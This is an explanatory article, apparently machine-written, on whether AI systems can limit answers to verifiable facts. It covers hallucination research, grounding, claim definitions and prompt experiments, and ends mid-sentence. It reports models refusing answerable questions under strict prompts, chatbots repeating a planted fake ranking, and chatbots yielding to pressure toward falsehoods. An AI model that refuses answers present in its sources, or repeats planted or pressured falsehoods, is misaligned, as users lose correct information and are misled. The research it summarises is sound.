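# Whether AI systems can restrict answers to verifiable facts, and how speculation is separated from documented claims

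## What a request for verifiable facts asks of an AI system

A facts-only instruction is a request that an AI system's answer contain only verifiable or sourced facts, with no inference or speculation. A developer can also build it into a product as a standing rule. People give such instructions to chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini because these systems can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, a failure researchers call hallucination. The instruction is meant to exclude hallucinations and the guesses and interpretation that even a careful human writer might add.

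A claim is verifiable if it is specific enough that evidence could show it to be true or false, so a wrong date is as verifiable as a right one. (Researchers have several stricter definitions.) Most people who ask for verifiable facts also want the claims to be true, or to come with a source they can open, and they would like to see easily which sentences rest on evidence and which the system added itself. A system can do one of these things without doing the others.

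### How a language model writes an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer ends.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, the "weights", to reduce its mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the usual measure of a mistake, called the cross-entropy loss:

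L = E[ −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

For each word xᵢ in a training text, the formula takes the probability p that the model assigned to that word given the words before it. It converts each probability into a penalty, adds up the penalties and averages over texts. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The formula uses only the text, not facts about the world outside it. If a training document has the wrong date for an event, the model gets a lower penalty for predicting the wrong date.

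OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the training text carry no true-or-false labels. It also explains why the resulting errors are uneven. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't infer a pet's birthday from patterns because it doesn't follow any.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a well-fitted model would still produce some errors after training on error-free text. They treat the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They then show that the model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text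 appear there exactly once, a freshly pre-trained model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time, so "it's only autocomplete" is a poor explanation of the problem.

A model that answers "I don't know" makes no false claim, but asking a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer doesn't guarantee that it will. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

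Later training adds some checking. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer and, for tasks such as maths and programming, outputs that pass a test of correctness. This can make a model more accurate, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity gives some indication of whether an answer is right. But the model still has no step that compares a sentence with the facts as it writes. Many newer systems write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps with hard problems, but that reasoning is also generated text.

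### What retrieval adds

Retrieval supplements a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone, with documents. Software turns the user's question into a search, fetches passages from the web or a private collection, and places them in the model's input next to the question. The model still generates its answer in the same way, but the passages now influence the probability of every word. It can now produce facts that were absent from its training, and the reader can check the answer against the passages.

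The pages a search finds can be relevant but wrong. Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and separates three decisions within retrieval: which evidence to look for, which source to trust, and which of the fetched passages the model uses. A mistake in any of them can produce the same wrong answer. For instance, a page about an institution's former head may closely match a question about its current head but be out of date.

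The BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how easy this can be to exploit. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes publishing an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs that put him first. Within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were repeating it as fact. A rival reporter later published a competing claim but did not displace him. Germain guesses that this was because the original story had by then spread to other pages, including a BBC article that described it as untrue.

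### True, sourced, both or neither

A claim is factual if it agrees with the world, and grounded, or faithful, if the supplied source supports it. Huang illustrates the difference with a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If a user asks who holds the office today, a system that repeats that name is faithful to the passage but wrong. The current holder's name would be right, although the passage does not support it. If the user asks who holds the office according to the document, the old name is correct.

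That leaves four possible combinations, and all of them turn up in practice.

An answer can be both true and sourced. For example, a system might name *Wonderwall Music* as George Harrison's first solo album and supply an encyclopedia paragraph that contains the fact.

A claim can be true but unsourced. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. The added detail may well be accurate, but the reference text does not contain it.

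A false claim is most likely to get past a reader when it comes with a link to a source. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. That is a fair point about how often ordinary users meet such errors, but in this case the model still supported a false claim with real links to unreliable articles.

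Finally, a claim can be both false and unsourced. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

The word "hallucination" means different things to different researchers and companies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term widened from text not grounded in the input to text that is untrue in general. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements, so the *Pride and Prejudice* detail would not count if the date is right. Alansari and Luqman would call that detail an "extrinsic" hallucination because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) instead use "extrinsic" to mean a conflict with real-world knowledge.

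*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on correctness. The definitions also distinguish unsupported claims from contradicted ones, since a reference may not cover a point.

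Software can check a sentence against a document but has no comparable way to check it against the world. Most attempts to enforce a facts-only instruction therefore test grounding, which is whether a source supports the sentence, and rely on the source being right. A strict grounding rule deletes some true sentences and lets through any falsehood that a source contains.

### Four kinds of statement

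Whether a sentence is true and sourced still doesn't determine its role in an answer. In an invented example, a user asks an AI system, "Why did the Millbrook road bridge close? Verifiable facts only." The system retrieves three documents.

- Source A is a council notice. It gives the closure date as 3 March, after an inspection found cracks in two bearings (the parts on which the deck rests).
- Source B is a newspaper article. Its reporter gives the date as 5 March and writes that residents blame lorries.
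- Source C is an engineer's report. The engineer found that both cracked bearings were corroded and describes the cause of the cracks as undetermined.

A *documented claim* is one that an identified source states or directly entails, whether or not the source is right. (A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is.) In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a practical test, which is whether an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is a passage and s is a sentence. They deliberately leave the truth of s out of the test and treat the quality of the source separately.

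An *inference* is a conclusion that is drawn from documented claims but not stated in any source. *Speculation* is a claim offered as possible but not established by the available evidence. An *opinion* is a judgement of value or preference, on which people can disagree even when they agree about all the evidence.

| Possible sentence in the answer | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on 3 March after an inspection found cracks in two bearings. | Documented claim | Source A |
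| The bridge closed on 5 March. | Documented claim | Source B, in conflict with Source A |
| Residents blame lorries. | Documented claim | Source B |
| Both cracked bearings were corroded. | Documented claim | Source C |
| The bridge closed because of the cracks. | Inference | Source A has "after", which gives the order of events |
| Corrosion may have caused the cracks. | Speculation | Source C leaves the cause open |
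| Lorries caused the cracks. | Speculation worded as fact | No source states or entails it |
| The council should have inspected the bridge sooner. | Opinion | A judgement about what the council ought to have done |

A hurried summary could easily turn one of the two sentences about lorries into the other. "According to the newspaper, residents blame lorries" passes the test that Rashkin and colleagues propose, but "According to the newspaper, lorries caused the cracks" fails it, because the reporter vouches only for what residents believe and the article doesn't mention cracks. Huang warns that document summaries can make this error by attaching a plausible but unsupported cause to a reported event, even when every name is correct.

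If an investigation later proves that lorries caused the cracks, the sentence will have been true but undocumented when the system wrote it. Both closure dates are documented, but if they refer to the same closure, at least one is false.

The border between a documented claim and an inference is less sharp than it appears in the table. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a source that lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can add these to get 558 minutes for the trilogy, but only by knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all the figures refer to the theatrical editions. Their test allows some reasoning of this kind. A stricter checker could reject the total, and would presumably reject "because of the cracks" as well. The Millbrook user, who asked why the bridge closed, would then receive only a sequence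 of events.

### Where a system can intervene

A developer can try to enforce the instruction before, during, or after the model's writing. Huang's review sorts the methods by what they change: the evidence in the input, the scores of candidate words, the model's internal states, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer.

Before the model generates an answer, the developer can choose which documents it receives and tell it how to use them. He and colleagues study a stricter version, in which the model receives a list of approved claims and may make no others. They require that the listed claims not contradict one another. The Millbrook sources give two closure dates, which would break that condition, so a person or a program would have to resolve the conflict first.

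Software can directly alter the model's choice of words during generation. One technique, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the retrieved passage and favours the words that the passage makes more likely. This grounds the answer more firmly in the passage but does not check whether the passage is true. Huang notes that if the passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the word that gets boosted. Other methods adjust the model's internal activity as it processes the text.

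After the system drafts an answer, a checker can split it into claims and compare each one with the sources. If the draft says "Lorries caused the cracks" but the sources report only that residents blame lorries, the checker could delete the claim, attribute it to the residents, or label it as speculation. The system can also give a partial answer, reporting the inspection's findings and adding that the cause of the cracks is undetermined.

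Most existing methods that draw on external evidence supply it before the model writes. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts 58% of these methods as retrieving documents before writing and another 20% as designed for tasks where the documents come with the request, such as summarising. A further 18% look for evidence after writing, and 4% retrieve it during writing. Huang describes a trade-off between the early and late approaches. Selecting source passages before writing makes each sentence easier to trace, but missing a passage can keep a valid fact out of the answer. Checking afterwards leaves the model freer to combine material, but the system must then find support for claims it has already written.

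## Where fact ends and interpretation begins

A program has to recognise interpretation before it can remove it from an answer. Some interpretation is easy to recognise, such as the opinion "The council should have inspected the bridge sooner." But a writer can also interpret while using only true sentences, by choosing which facts to include and how to connect them. A list of forbidden words can't detect this, and careful readers of the same source text often disagree about whether a given sentence goes beyond it.

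### Three definitions of a verifiable claim

Researchers who build fact-checking software need an exact definition of a verifiable claim, because the software has to select what to check, sentence by sentence.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with all the modifiers that help identify the people, things and events in it. An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993, and a state is a standing condition, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. Their tool for scoring the accuracy of long answers, *VERISCORE*, skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion.

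Earlier tools cut sentences into the smallest pieces they could. Song and colleagues object that some sentences lose their meaning that way, citing the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for impeaching presidents only over serious misconduct. Their example also shows a limit of the definition, because "set a precedent" is phrased as an event, but historians must judge whether the impeachment did so.

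In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present Claimify, a tool for extracting claims from text. It accepts a statement if someone could objectively verify it as true or false and it is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. Their guidelines for annotators (the people who label examples) divide one sentence into a factual claim and an interpretation. The claim is "California and New York implemented incentives for renewable energy adoption", which a fact-checker can look up in the two states' laws and budgets. The interpretation is the rest of the sentence, "highlighting the broader importance of sustainability in policy decisions". No record could settle whether this part is true, because it is the writer's own comment, although the grammar makes it look like something the two states did.

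It isn't always clear whether a comment comes from the writer or from the person being described. In another Claimify example, John emphasises the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". If John made the point about mentorship, the clause reports something he said, which a fact-checker can check, but if the writer added it, it is interpretation. Claimify discards the whole sentence when the context doesn't show who made the point.

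Metropolitansky and Larson took their basic definition from *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which studies political speeches. Fact and opinion often share a sentence in these speeches. For example, a governor who thanks "my wife of 34 years" expresses gratitude and also states the length of a marriage. Ni and colleagues count a sentence as a factual claim if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even if it also contains opinion. They object to an earlier dataset that excluded all opinions, because a speaker could then avoid fact-checking by putting "I believe" in front of "hydroxychloroquine cures COVID".

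They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree. "Birmingham is small" is an opinion. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is easier to check, and adding "in population size" specifies which figures to compare. Their annotators could answer "maybe" for cases in between. Some of their rulings are debatable. For example, they count "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because rankings and surveys exist, though many people would call it an opinion.

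Metropolitansky and Larson ran several tools for identifying factual claims on the same 396 chatbot answers. VeriScore found a factual claim in 40% of the sentences, Claimify in 58% and AFaCTA in 71%. SAFE, an older tool with no instructions for sentences that lack factual claims, found claims in 99%. Some of the gap comes from mistakes, since VeriScore missed about a third of the sentences that human annotators had marked as containing a claim. Even so, a system that kept only "verifiable" sentences would give a much shorter answer with one tool than with another.

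None of the three definitions separates documented claims from inferences, either. "The bridge closed because of the cracks" and "Lorries caused the cracks" each describe one event, are specific enough to check and contain no opinion. A filter for verifiability would therefore let both through, even though no Millbrook source supports the second.

### How interpretation enters true sentences

Suppose the Millbrook user receives this answer: "An inspection found cracks in two bearings. Both cracked bearings were corroded." The council notice and the engineer's report support both sentences. But the answer omits that the engineer described the cause as undetermined, and many readers will conclude that corrosion caused the cracks. If the system had replaced the sentence about corrosion with "Residents blame lorries", those readers would suspect lorries. An answer shorter than its sources has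 to leave something out, so a system that sticks to facts still has to choose which ones to include.

The order of the sentences also affects what readers infer. "Residents blame lorries. The engineer describes the cause as undetermined" leaves the cause in doubt. If the sentences are reversed, the residents seem to supply the explanation that the engineer could not.

Paraphrase can change how far a writer vouches for a claim. "Residents point out that lorries damage the bridge" is close to "Residents blame lorries", but a writer who uses "point out" accepts that the residents are right. Metropolitansky and Larson found a language model making a related change. The original sentence mentioned Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed, and the model turned this from a claim about Einstein's thinking into a claim about light.

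A writer who calls the Millbrook event an "emergency closure" is using a category that appears in none of the three documents. Whether the phrase is accurate depends on what counts as an emergency, which the council may define in its own rules. Generalisation can cause a similar problem. The engineer reported corrosion in the two cracked bearings, but "the bridge's bearings were corroded" suggests that all of them were. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a man who expresses support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim seems to cover healthcare and AI too, so a fact-checker who finds that he opposes regulation in those areas might wrongly reject it.

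Connectives are the hardest words to keep free of interpretation. The council notice links the closure to the inspection only with "after". But the user asked why the bridge closed, and people normally take the answer to a "why" question as a reason, so "after" reads much like "because". The system could accurately add that the notice gives no explicit reason for the closure, but this might make the closure seem mysterious when it isn't.

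### Wikipedia's rule on combining sources

Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, editors may not combine fact A and fact B to reach or imply a conclusion C that the sources don't state, even if both facts come from the same source. They may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already published the same argument about the same topic.

The policy illustrates the problem with two sentences that state the same facts about the United Nations. Both give the organisation's stated objective of maintaining international peace and security. One continues "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world", which implies that the UN has failed. The other uses "and" instead of "but" and says "only 160 wars", which implies that it has done rather well.

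Software could apply part of this rule by searching the sources for any conclusion a draft states outright and flagging the sentence if it finds nothing. Wiki Education's *No original research*, a training page for new editors, describes two hypothetical sources, a government report that a company was fined for dumping hazardous waste in a river and a journal article that a species of frog there went extinct in 2003. A program could flag "The pollution contributed to the extinction of the frogs", because neither source makes that connection. But if the writer deleted that sentence and left the fine and the extinction side by side, each fact would pass a check against its source, and readers would probably still blame the company. To catch this, the program would have to predict what readers will conclude from the two facts together.

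Simpler rules do worse. A ban on "because", "but" and "therefore" would remove causes that the sources state, and it would miss interpretations implied without those words. A ban on combining sources would prevent an answer from pointing out that the council and the newspaper give different dates for the Millbrook closure, which the user would surely want to know.

Wikipedia's exceptions also depend on judgement. Editors may do routine calculations, such as working out a person's age, if they agree that the result is correct and meaningfully reflects the sources. Wikipedia's page on combining sources describes a tram that some sources call the SM53 and others the Høka. An editor who recognises that both names refer to the same tram may use both sets of sources, although this requires a small inference.

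Even a single word can start a dispute. *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 37* (2016) records a case in which a Wikipedia editor wanted to call the psychologist Timothy Leary a philosopher and had added six sources to the one already cited. Two others still objected that this was original research. A language model could read Wikipedia's policy and give a verdict on such a case, but its verdict would be a judgement, like the editors'.

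### How often people disagree about what a text implies

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether careful readers always agree on what a text implies. If they did, software could at least learn from their judgments.

Language researchers have mostly counted a statement as following from a text if a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true, which is a looser standard than strict entailment. One widely used dataset labels "Ichidani's historical heritage is important" as following from "Historical heritage is very much the theme at Ichidani". The inference is reasonable, but the source sentence doesn't guarantee it. A checker trained on examples like this could approve claims that a strict facts-only instruction should exclude.

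Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 pairs of sentences from five such datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. The raters assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was, from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled the ratings because some people use the ends of a slider more than others do.

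If people differed only through carelessness, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value, in the shape of one bell curve. If they read the sentences in different ways, a mixture of several curves should fit better:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

p(x) is the probability density the model gives to a rating x. Each N is a bell curve centred at μₖ with spread σₖ, and πₖ is its weight in the mixture. If half the raters thought a conclusion followed and half thought the text left it open, the model would need two curves. The researchers held back ten ratings for each pair and compared how well the single curve and the mixture predicted them.

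For most pairs, the mixture made no difference. When it used more than one curve, though, it nearly always predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the single curve, and often better. The split between groups of raters was therefore repeatable. The disagreements also persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or varied the amount of context.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) reviews research on where such disagreements come from. In one example, an organisation hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people when its new building opens. Some annotators concluded that it already had a waiting list, while others thought the text left this open. The paper also reports that when researchers relabelled an early entailment dataset and filtered out the problematic examples, human judges still agreed only 91% of the time. If that rate held for the sentences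 in a chatbot's answer, judges would disagree about roughly one sentence in ten.

Researchers have to decide how to treat disputed cases. Annotators for *X-PARADE* (2023), a dataset of paragraphs in different languages, disagreed about whether one paragraph about hares implied that the animal "changes its behavior in spring" or whether this was new information. The dataset counts a detail as inferable if at least one annotator had a reason to infer it. A strict facts-only checker would need nearly the opposite rule, rejecting a sentence if there is even one reasonable doubt about it.

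Some disagreements are mistakes. Jayaweera and Dorr note that annotators can accept a conclusion because it shares many words with the original text, even when the meaning is different. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes other disputed labels, where usually only one answer was correct, and attributes the errors to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. Readers could easily make this error in the Millbrook case. Someone who can't think of another reason to close a bridge, such as planned works, will accept "because of the cracks" as part of the council's notice.

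### When two different answers are both right

In *Hallucination vs interpretation* (2025), Long, Boscardin and colleagues measured how much these differences matter when an AI system extracts information from documents. They used a published review of research on AI in medical education, whose human authors had answered a set of questions about each publication. Long and colleagues put 17 of these questions to a language model for all 187 publications and compared its 3,179 responses with the human ones. The questions ranged from a paper's title and country to its reasons for using AI. For each question, the model had to find relevant quotations, explain how they led to an answer and then give it.

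They analysed the disagreements using answers from GPT-4o, now an old model:

| Outcome | Number | Share of 3,179 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human responses disagreed | 769 | 24.2% |
| AI response inaccurate | 48 | 1.51% |
| Human response inaccurate | 139 | 4.37% |
| Interpretive difference, with neither response inaccurate | 583 | 18.3% |

In one case both responses were inaccurate, so the last three rows add up to one more than 769.

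GPT-4o's inaccuracies were omissions and wrong classifications. Long and colleagues found no case where it attributed a statement to a publication that did not contain it. The human reviewers sometimes made this error, for example by listing the United States as a location for a study carried out only in Britain.

In 330 of the 583 interpretive differences, both responses were complete and justifiable. For example, the AI and human summaries of results disagreed for 83 papers, and both were justifiable for 73 of them. In the other 253 of the 583 differences, at least one response lacked detail or chose a category next to the best one. Some of those look more like incomplete work than interpretation, so the 18.3% figure probably overstates interpretive disagreement.

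Two of the researchers answered five of the questions again for 30 publications, and their answers matched the original human answers no better than the AI's did. Agreement was high on a study's aims and results, but low on its reasons for using AI and its place on a four-level scale of how far AI had changed a teaching task.

The low error rate for AI should be treated with some caution. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, helped judge the errors by comparing each response with the publication, and it may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o. The researchers also kept rewording their prompts until agreement with the human answers stopped improving, so a user's first attempt would probably match less well. All the researchers are named as inventors on a provisional patent application for the extraction method. The finding that some questions produce more disagreement than others is better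 supported, because comparisons between people showed it too.

On these figures, a facts-only instruction that eliminated every AI inaccuracy would still have left more than 700 of the 769 disagreements. Instructions that define the categories or specify how much detail to include might reduce the rest, but two good summaries of the same results can still differ.

### The clear cases

The distinction between fact and interpretation is useful despite its fuzzy boundary, because many sentences fall clearly on one side. When Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators decided whether sentences contained a factual claim, their agreement started at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.72 after two practice rounds, with discussion of the disputed cases. For the 82% of sentences on which both annotators felt confident, it was 0.86. On a similar scale, agreement between Ni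 and colleagues' two experts was 0.69 for political speeches and 0.58 for tweets, and most of their disagreements concerned statements too vague to check easily.

People can also agree fairly well on whether evidence supports a claim. Song and colleagues gave three annotators the same 50 claims with search results for each, and all three reached the same verdict on 82% of them. In Long and colleagues' study, the yes-or-no question of whether a paper used natural language processing (software that works with human language) produced only nine disagreements, and at most one answer was justifiable in each.

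Some claims about the bridge are easy to classify. "The council notice gives the closure date as 3 March" is a documented fact, while "Lorries caused the cracks" appears in none of the three documents. People would disagree about "The bridge closed because of the cracks". A developer can settle such cases with a convention, such as allowing a causal claim only when a source explicitly states it. This would sometimes make the answer less helpful, but two people checking it would usually agree. The instruction "verifiable facts only" does not specify which convention the user wants.

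These agreement figures are for single sentences and claims. The annotators didn't judge whether an answer left out the engineer's uncertainty or put the residents' theory last. A developer can therefore set a fairly clear standard for each sentence, and the system can still produce a misleading answer. The user would have to read the sources to notice.

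## What happens when a model is told not to speculate

Adding "verifiable facts only" to a question changes which answers a chatbot is likely to give, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. The model may write more cautiously, decline more questions, or rely more on the documents in the conversation and less on what it learned in training. But the instruction gives the model no information about which claims are true, so it doesn't correct, for example, a wrong date the model learned for an event.

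### The "Reality Filter", rule by rule

One widely shared facts-only instruction is the "Reality Filter", a list of ten rules that people paste into a chatbot's settings. Some of its promoters say it stops ChatGPT from hallucinating. A writer for the newsletter The Shift compares it to a truth serum, though the same article says that most AI tools don't detect their own errors. The promoters' evidence is personal experience, such as months of use without regrets, so any success rate they advertise is untested. Bhargava's objection in *The Dangerous Fiction of the AI Reality Filter*, that it only works "sometimes", is also an opinion.

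The table paraphrases the rules and merges two that both protect the user's own text.

| Rule | What a model can do | What it would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Never present generated, inferred or speculative content as fact | Hedge more often | A way to tell which of its sentences are inferences (all of them are generated) |
| Admit when it can't verify something directly | Print the admission | Something to verify the claim against |
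| Start unverified sentences with [Inference], [Speculation] or [Unverified] | Print the labels | A way to tell which sentences need which label |
| Ask for missing information instead of guessing | Ask when a request is plainly incomplete | A way to tell when it is guessing |
| Label the whole response if any part is unverified | Add the label | A correct verdict on every part |
| Don't paraphrase, reinterpret or alter the user's input unless asked | Comply, since the input is in front of it | Nothing |
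| Label claims with words such as "prevent" or "guarantee", unless sourced | Spot the words | A real source, which usually means retrieval |
| Label claims about how language models behave, and note that they rest on observed patterns | Add the label and the note | Evidence that someone observed the patterns |
| Print a set correction after breaking the rules | Print it when the user complains | A way to notice the breach unprompted |

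The word "verify" causes most of the trouble. Without retrieval, a model has no source to check a sentence against, so the instruction, taken literally, would require it to disclaim every fact it states, including that Paris is in France. If it disclaims only some facts, it chooses them by the same process that produced the sentences. With retrieval, it can at least check whether the retrieved text supports a sentence.

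Some of the rules would cause problems even if a model followed them perfectly. In the Millbrook case, one guess about lorries would put an "unverified" label on the whole response, including the council's closure date, so the user couldn't see which sentence was doubtful. The list of suspicious words would flag "Vaccines prevent measles" but not "Lorries caused the cracks".

An audit by the Rochester Institute of Technology tested something close to the self-check these rules assume. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, the researchers had several chatbots produce true and false statements about 1,000 films and 1,000 novels, then verify them. Over more than 40,000 questions, no model was fully consistent with itself. Full consistency is a demanding standard, and a model that falls short of it could still attach its warnings to the right sentences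 more often than chance.

The researchers also nudged the chatbots towards false statements. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated the falsehoods nearly half the time, while Claude resisted best. A chatbot that gives way under pressure may undermine the correction rule by printing the correction because the user objected, even if its original statement was right.

### Declining to answer when the answer is there

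Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* advises against open-ended bans such as "do not infer" or "do not guess". A model can apply such a ban so broadly that it fails at basic arithmetic or doesn't combine information from different parts of a document. The guide's example is "What was the profit? Do not infer." If the accounts list only income and costs, the model has to subtract costs from income, which the instruction forbids if read strictly. Google recommends telling the model to draw deductions from the supplied text and avoid outside knowledge. This is a developer's advice about its own product, without test results to show how often the problem occurs.

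Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured the effect of a milder instruction. They inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's cycle of novels, *La Comédie Humaine*, so that models could not answer from what they had learned in training. They varied the length of the text from 10% to 100% of what each model could accept, and placed the facts at ten different depths. For each combination of length and depth, the model answered 30 questions under an ordinary prompt and again under a "Don't Make It Up" prompt.

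Some questions asked for facts stated outright in the text, which the researchers call literal extraction. Others required an inference from one or more stated facts. A third group tested faithfulness, meaning whether the model recognised that the text did not contain the answer.

Both prompts allowed any answer that followed directly and clearly from the story, so the experiment does not show what happens when a user bans all inference. The stricter prompt also told the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story neither stated nor implied the information. It prohibited assumptions and ended with "Don't make it up."

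Averaged over all lengths and depths, the scores changed as follows, with the ordinary prompt first:

| Model | Stated facts found (%) | Inferences correct (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

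GPT-5-mini made up far fewer answers under the strict prompt, but it also missed more facts that were in the text. This loss was much larger at the model's full context length of 272,000 tokens, where extraction fell from 89% to 72% and correct inferences from 88% to 68%, while faithfulness rose from 73% to 90%.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax" and attribute it to refusals. They point out that refusing every question would score 100% for faithfulness, so the score means little without the other two. GPT-5-mini's faithfulness improved most in the same long texts where its extraction failed, which suggests that it was refusing more often without getting better at telling whether a fact was in the text.

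A mistaken refusal can also be a false statement. If a model answers "not mentioned in the text" and the fact is on page 300, the answer is wrong. A user who asked for facts only would have little reason to doubt it, because it sounds like the restraint they requested. Whether that error is worse than a fabricated answer depends on how much each would harm the user.

The other models show that greater faithfulness doesn't have to come with a large loss of extraction. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost less than one point of extraction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, although Haiku had plenty of room to improve.

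Some of GPT-5-mini's gain may come from having a set phrase to use when an answer was missing, because the ordinary prompt contained no such phrase and instructed the model to give the most logical answer. GPT-5-mini also graded all the answers, including its own, but a human who checked 60 of its grades agreed with 59.

### Answering only from the documents

An instruction to use only the supplied documents can have a very large effect. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested this instruction on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short links such as "Sungkyunkwan University – country – South Korea". The study used 125 questions and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

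Canedo scored each answer by how well its words matched the correct answer, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that match the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that the model produced. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer with no matching words scores 0.

In one condition, the models received no facts, only a note that none were available. Their average F1 was 0.035 under a strict prompt to "answer using only the provided facts" and 0.299 under a looser prompt. Canedo calls the looser prompt "permissive" in some places and in others describes it as a plain request to answer to the best of the model's knowledge. A reworded strict prompt gave 0.019, so the effect didn't depend on one phrase.

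The models could evidently answer some of the questions from parametric knowledge, but under the strict prompt they mostly withheld those answers. The prompt therefore works for a user who wants only documented claims, but it removes correct answers along with wrong ones.

Canedo warns against using the eightfold gap to judge how much the instruction would hurt performance in a real product, where retrieval normally supplies some facts. The more useful comparison would give the models the right facts under both prompts. Canedo ran it, but the result was unreliable because the strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring software could parse more easily than free text. On the same answers, the strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the scoring included a backup method for parsing free text, and to raise it by 0.039 when it didn't.

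The gap had already misled Canedo once. An early comparison seemed to show that supplying facts made models worse at questions that required three or four steps. But the models with facts had the strict prompt and the others had a looser one, so the comparison mixed the effects of the facts and the instruction. When both groups had the strict prompt, the facts clearly helped on questions of up to three steps and the four-step result was inconclusive, so Canedo retracted the original finding.

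A model can also follow its documents faithfully and still give a wrong answer. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions to study this, each with an "Insufficient information" option. One asks for Nebraska's basic minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. The researchers wrote three passages for it:

- The correct passage gives $4.25 for 1 January 1997.
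- The out-of-scope passage gives $5.15 for 1 January 1998. This is true, but it concerns the wrong year.
- The false passage gives $5.15 for 1 January 1997.

They tested six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary prompt contained no guidance on how to use the passages. The context-faithful prompt instructed the model to use only evidence about the exact case in the question and not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge. The model was to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence was insufficient or contained an unresolvable conflict.

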